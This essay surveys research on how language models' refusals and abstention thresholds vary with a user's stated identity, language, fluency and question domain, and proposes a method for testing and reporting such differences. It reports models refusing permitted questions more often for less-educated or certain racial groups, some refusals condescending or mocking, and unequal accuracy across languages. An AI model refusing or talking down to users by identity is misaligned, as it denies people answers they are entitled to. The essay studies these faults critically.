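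A developer might deliberately set stricter rules for teenagers, but has no good reason to vary refusals by the football team a user supports. The results for prohibited information are less reliable than the political ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies in sets of five, and Li and colleagues compared two sets that described the same ethnic group. They found that refusals differed significantly for requests for prohibited information, but not for political requests. Some of the apparent effect of gender or age may therefore come from the wording of particular biographies. The refusal rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the experiment kept only requests that the model had refused for some users and not others.

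Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, looked at factual questions instead. They put a short biography before 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. The table shows how often each model declined to choose an answer.

| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native English speaker |
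|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. Some of its refusals included the explanation that it couldn't answer confidently because the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience. A user's schooling may be a reason to change the threshold for answering her, but it doesn't affect whether the model's answer about chemistry is correct. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

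GPT-4 was significantly less accurate on the misconception questions for less educated users. Since it refused almost nobody, the difference must consist mainly of wrong answers. A stricter threshold for answering should at least make the remaining answers more reliable, but these users got more errors without any extra caution. The biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the results describe models from 2024.

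More recent studies test related questions rather than repeating these experiments. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models how an imagined person, not the user, would classify a text, specifying that person's gender, race, religion or disability status. When models rated how offensive a text was, refusals fell from 87.4% in Llama 2 13B to 0.1% in Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen 2.5 32B never refused. In Google's Gemma models, refusals rose from 0.2% in the first 7B version to 13.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Averaged across models and tasks, the personas that drew the most refusals were "Black" (14.7%) and "White" (12.3%), so mentioning any race may have triggered many of them.

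The wording of the task also greatly affected how often some models refused. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the time when the prompt left the form of the reply open, but almost never when told to reply only with a label. The open format was one of three equally common formats, so it accounts for almost all of the model's overall refusal rate of 13.2%. A tester who had used only one format could have reported either a serious problem or none, depending on the format.

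A stated identity can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests that put a demographic description before clinical questions and kept the medical facts the same. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Some descriptions changed more than 60% of the answers from one model, OpenBioLLM. To attribute all of these changes to the descriptions, a tester would need to know how often each model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.

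Real users rarely describe themselves to a model. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examined what models pick up from earlier conversation, and found statistically significant but small differences between groups in high-stakes answers. The models were poor at working out who the user was, and most of the differences arose because groups talked about different topics. A system could therefore treat two groups differently without representing either group, and deleting names and ages from its memory wouldn't fix that.

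How often a model refuses can also depend on who the question is about. *VISTA* (2026) compared six models that answer questions about photographs. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time when the person pictured was Asian and 49.1% when the person was Middle Eastern, and Qwen2-VL also refused most often for Asian people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. A clinic testing questions about a child's dose should therefore vary the child's name as well as the parent's description.

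### Languages, regions and fluency

A confidence score that helps predict whether a model's answer is correct in one language may not do so in another. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of deciding when to abstain in eight languages with plenty of training data and seven with little, including Bengali and Tamil. It counted a decision as right if the model answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong. When Aya-13B, a multilingual model, stated its confidence on translated exam questions, 61.3% of decisions were right in the languages with plenty of data and 48.6% in those with little.

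In the languages with little data, the model gave the same confidence, such as 0.8, for almost every question. A threshold of 0.75 would then release almost every answer, and a threshold of 0.85 would withhold almost every answer. A Tamil speaker adjusting the threshold could therefore only turn nearly all answers on or off.

Feng and colleagues reduced the gap by having the model criticise its draft in three languages related to the user's before it decided whether to answer. With Aya-13B, about 63% of decisions were then right in each set of languages. With GPT-4, a gap remained, with 78.5% right in one set and 67.8% in the other.

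Refusing more and refusing less can both put a group at a disadvantage. *TiEBe* (2025) attributes most of Qwen2-72B's drop in accuracy on non-English questions about world events to extra refusals. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) found too few refusals on questions about elections held after a model's training data ended, which the model should always decline. Models tended to abstain less and assume a result when the election was in Africa or Asia, so people asking about those elections would have got more replies but been worse informed.

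Explicit refusals of medical questions now seem rare in many languages. *HealMed* (2026) measured them in nine. GPT-4o declined 2.0% of questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. The rates for each language rise in steps of 0.25%, which suggests about 400 questions per language, so the Zulu figure may represent only eight refusals. These figures don't show that the models are equally reliable in every language, because a model that never declines a Zulu question may be guessing at some of them.

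Differences can also arise within one language. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 English writing prompts with controlled levels of fluency. Moving a prompt up one step on a four-step scale for a quality such as organisation or vocabulary raised the reply's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies. The effects are small, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure abstention, but the results suggest that testers who only add spelling mistakes to a prompt will miss part of what less fluent users experience.

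### How abstaining can widen a gap

A system that abstains more often usually makes fewer errors overall, but the people it gets wrong most often may not benefit. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. They chose five datasets of images and text in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer.

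In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a tube to drain it. A classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have a tube yet, the ones a doctor most needs to find. It may make these mistakes with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would then remove low-confidence answers, including correct ones, but leave these mistakes in place.

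Jones and colleagues tested a classifier on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and raised the threshold until the classifier answered half the questions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The error rate therefore fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next worst. When the task was identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.

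Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers to be about equally accurate in all groups when they had to answer everything. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, which developers often lack. The experiments used image and text classifiers, not conversational models. A language model that has learned a misleading cue could still fail in the same way, and the clinic couldn't correct this by choosing a stricter threshold.

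### What an answer means when thresholds vary

Even differences that the profile intends make answers harder to interpret, because unhedged answers look the same to the user whatever threshold they had to meet. If the threshold is 0.95 in medicine and 0.5 in trivia, an unhedged medical answer from a well-calibrated model has more than a 95% chance of being right, while an unhedged trivia answer may have little more than a 50% chance.

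With the 100 invented drafts from earlier, a threshold of 0.5 releases 80 answers, of which 14 are wrong. A parent who catches a few of those mistakes in a film quiz may stop trusting the system's medical answers, even though they have passed a much stricter test. If she starts with medicine, she may trust the film answers too much. She also can't always tell which threshold applies, because the system might treat a question about grapefruit juice and a tablet as one about food.

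The meaning of a non-answer also varies by domain. In trivia, "I don't know" means that the model's best guess is probably wrong, but in medicine the model may have withheld an answer with a 94% chance of being right. Thresholds that vary between users cause another problem, because people share answers. If a nurse forwards a reply that passed her threshold of 0.74, the parent who receives it can't see that the model would have withheld it under the parent's own, stricter threshold.

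Showing the threshold next to each answer gives the user another number to misread, and people will probably stop reading a label that appears on every reply. If the model is badly calibrated in a domain, the label also misstates how reliable its answers are. Leaving the threshold out is risky too, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment didn't infer from refusals that the remaining answers were more accurate.

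A reasonable compromise is to show the threshold whenever the user asks and when it changes, for instance when a conversation moves from films to medicine. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether this helps. A developer could test it by showing people 20 answers from each domain, with and without the threshold displayed, and asking how many they expect to be right. If their estimates are more accurate when the threshold is displayed, it is worth showing.

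Alternatively, the system could keep the meaning of an unhedged answer constant. Unhedged answers on every subject would need a probability above 0.9, and a lower threshold for trivia would only let the system add hedged answers. Of the 100 drafts, it would state 40 plainly, hedge 40 and withhold 20. The parent wouldn't need to know any thresholds to read these replies correctly. But half of the trivia answers would be hedged, which would irritate some users and might lead others to ignore the hedges.

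### A test in five steps

To find unintended differences, a tester can change one thing at a time and record whether the system answers or abstains.

1. Repeat the same prompt in a new conversation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some decisions will flip although nothing has changed. This flip rate is the baseline for the other steps.
2. Paraphrase the question while keeping its meaning. The versions should include formal, informal and badly organised ones, and someone should check that they still ask for the same thing. The instructions around the question need the same treatment, since Moon raised average abstention from 20% to 91% by adding one line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain".
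3. Change only the description of the user. The comparison should be with a neutral description of similar length, because adding any introduction can change how a model replies. Each identity needs several differently worded descriptions.
4. Change only the threshold. As it rises, no question should go from declined to answered, though such reversals affected up to 40% of the questions for one of Moon's models.
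5. Move between domains within one conversation. The tester can ask about a dose on its own, then after ten questions about films, and then after the user has said that guesses about films are fine. The decision about the dose should be the same each time.

The tester should also record the draft, its probability, the domain the system assigned and the threshold it applied. Suppose changing the user's description turns an answer into a refusal. If the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.85, the developer needs to check the confidence score. If the threshold rose, the system may have inferred something about the user that nobody declared. An external threshold always passes the fourth step when the draft and its score stay fixed, but it can fail the third, because changing the description may change both the draft and its score.

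Whoever labels the replies shouldn't see the user's description, in case it influences the label. Keyword searches can also miss refusals. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave minors the fewest stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and changed the subject instead. A search for those phrases would have made minors look better served than they were.

### From a flip rate to a finding

Suppose repeating the prompt flips 6% of decisions and changing the user's description flips 9%. The difference of 3 percentage points may be due to chance. To calculate a confidence interval for the difference, the tester needs to know how many questions flipped in only one of the two comparisons.

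Let b be the number that flipped only when the description changed, c the number that flipped only on repetition, and n the number of questions. The excess is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

With 1,000 questions, there are 60 flips on repetition and 90 with the new description. If 40 questions flipped in both comparisons, 50 flipped only with the new description (b) and 20 only on repetition (c). The standard error of the difference is 0.83 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. With the same proportions in 200 questions, the interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the test couldn't rule out that the description made no difference.

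The direction of the flips matters at least as much as their number. Suppose that 30 of the 60 flips on repetition are towards abstaining and 30 towards answering, while 70 of the 90 flips with the new description are towards abstaining and 20 towards answering. The new description has then raised the abstention rate by 50 questions in 1,000, or 5 points, although the excess flip rate is only 3 points. If the new description instead flipped 60 decisions, all towards abstaining, the flip rate would still be 6% and the excess would be zero, but the abstention rate would have risen by 6 points.

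Whether the 5-point rise in abstention is a fault depends on what changed in the user profile. If the user changed from a logged-in nurse to a parent, the clinic's settings should raise abstention, and the tester should check that the withheld drafts had probabilities between the two thresholds. If only the user's nationality changed, the settings give no reason for a rise.

The interval covers only the descriptions the tester used. If one biography of an Iranian user raises abstention by 5 points and another lowers it by 2, asking a thousand questions won't show which is typical. The tester needs more biographies, and should calculate the interval from the variation between biographies as well as between questions. If the tester compares 20 identities and none of them affects abstention, about one of the 95% intervals should still exclude zero by chance.

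A small test may miss a large difference, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the system is consistent. The developer could decide in advance that a shift of up to 2 points is acceptable, and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval for the shift lies between −2 and 2.

### What to report for each group

Wen and colleagues recommend combining several measures because no single one captures all aspects of performance. The most useful measures for an abstention profile are coverage, selective risk, over-abstention and the share of non-monotone decisions, each reported separately by domain and group. A decision is non-monotone if the system answers a question at a strict threshold but declines it at a looser one.

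To measure over-abstention, the tester can have someone grade a group's withheld drafts and check how often drafts with similar scores were right. If a threshold of 0.90 is meant to release drafts with at least a 90% chance of being right, and the group's drafts that scored 0.85 were right 95% of the time, those drafts should have been released.

The table shows an invented report on questions about doses. Over-abstention is the share of all questions on which the system withheld a draft it should have released.

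| Group | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-abstention | Non-monotone decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, fluent English | 0.90 | 40% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Nurses, fluent English | 0.74 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Parents, Polish | 0.90 | 40% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| Parents, less fluent English | 0.90 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 6% |

Nurses get more answers and more errors than parents who write fluent English, as their lower threshold implies. Parents who write in Polish get as many answers as fluent English-speaking parents, but three times as many of those answers are wrong. Parents who write less fluent English get reliable answers, but only half as many as they should. The first problem shows up only in accuracy and the second only in abstention rates, so a report should include both. The parents who write less fluent English also have a higher rate of non-monotone decisions.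 This suggests that the wording of their questions is affecting the decision whether to answer, although the tester should first check how often the decision reverses when the same question is repeated.

### The case for one policy

A developer could avoid much of this work by using the same threshold for everyone. Users would only have to learn once what an answer means, and it would mean the same thing to anyone they forwarded it to. Two people who asked the same question would be entitled to the same reply. Nobody would gain by falsely claiming to be a nurse, and the system wouldn't have to store evidence of how cautious or gullible each user was.

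A uniform policy would also be simpler to audit, because any consistent difference between users is a fault. With a profile, the auditor must first find out which settings applied, and a developer can explain away an unfair difference by pointing to one of them. A declared difference can also be objectionable in itself. The earlier formula sets a higher threshold for people who catch fewer errors. If the developer estimated users' ability to catch errors from their schooling, less educated users would get fewer answers by design, including those who check everything carefully.

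Applying the same threshold to every user doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a system releases any answer with a confidence score of at least 0.8, and the model gives a score of 0.85 to 100 drafts in English and 100 in Swahili. The system releases all 200, but only 65 of the Swahili answers are right, compared with 85 of the English ones. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to losing 4 points for a wrong answer, gaining 1 for a right answer and getting 0 for declining. The English answers therefore score 85 − 15 × 4 = 25 and the Swahili answers score 65 − 35 × 4 = −75, so Swahili speakers would have been better off if the system had declined to answer. Calibrating the scores separately for each language would fix this.

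Even a perfectly calibrated model can answer one group more often than another. Suppose it drafts 100 answers for each group and releases those with at least a 0.8 probability of being correct. For the first group, 80 drafts have a probability of 0.9 and 20 have 0.5. For the second, 40 have 0.9 and 60 have 0.5. Selective risk is 10% for both groups, but coverage is 80% for the first and 40% for the second. Raising the second group's coverage to 80% would mean releasing 40 of its drafts at 0.5, which would increase its selective risk to 30%. To give the second group equal coverage without extra errors, the model would need to know more about that group's questions.

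Calibrating by group also requires knowing which group each user belongs to. A system can usually detect the language of a question, but it would have to ask about or guess a user's ethnicity or schooling, and then store that information. For those groups, a developer could test the model with volunteers or paid testers who agree to describe themselves, and correct the underlying model rather than adjust the threshold for each user.

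The arguments for uniformity are strongest against thresholds that depend on who the user is. They are weaker against thresholds that depend on the subject, because a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film date, and the developer can publish those settings for anyone to check. If users can only raise a domain's minimum, and only a verified role can lower it, the threshold should never change with a user's nationality, fluency or football team, and an auditor could treat any such change as a fault.
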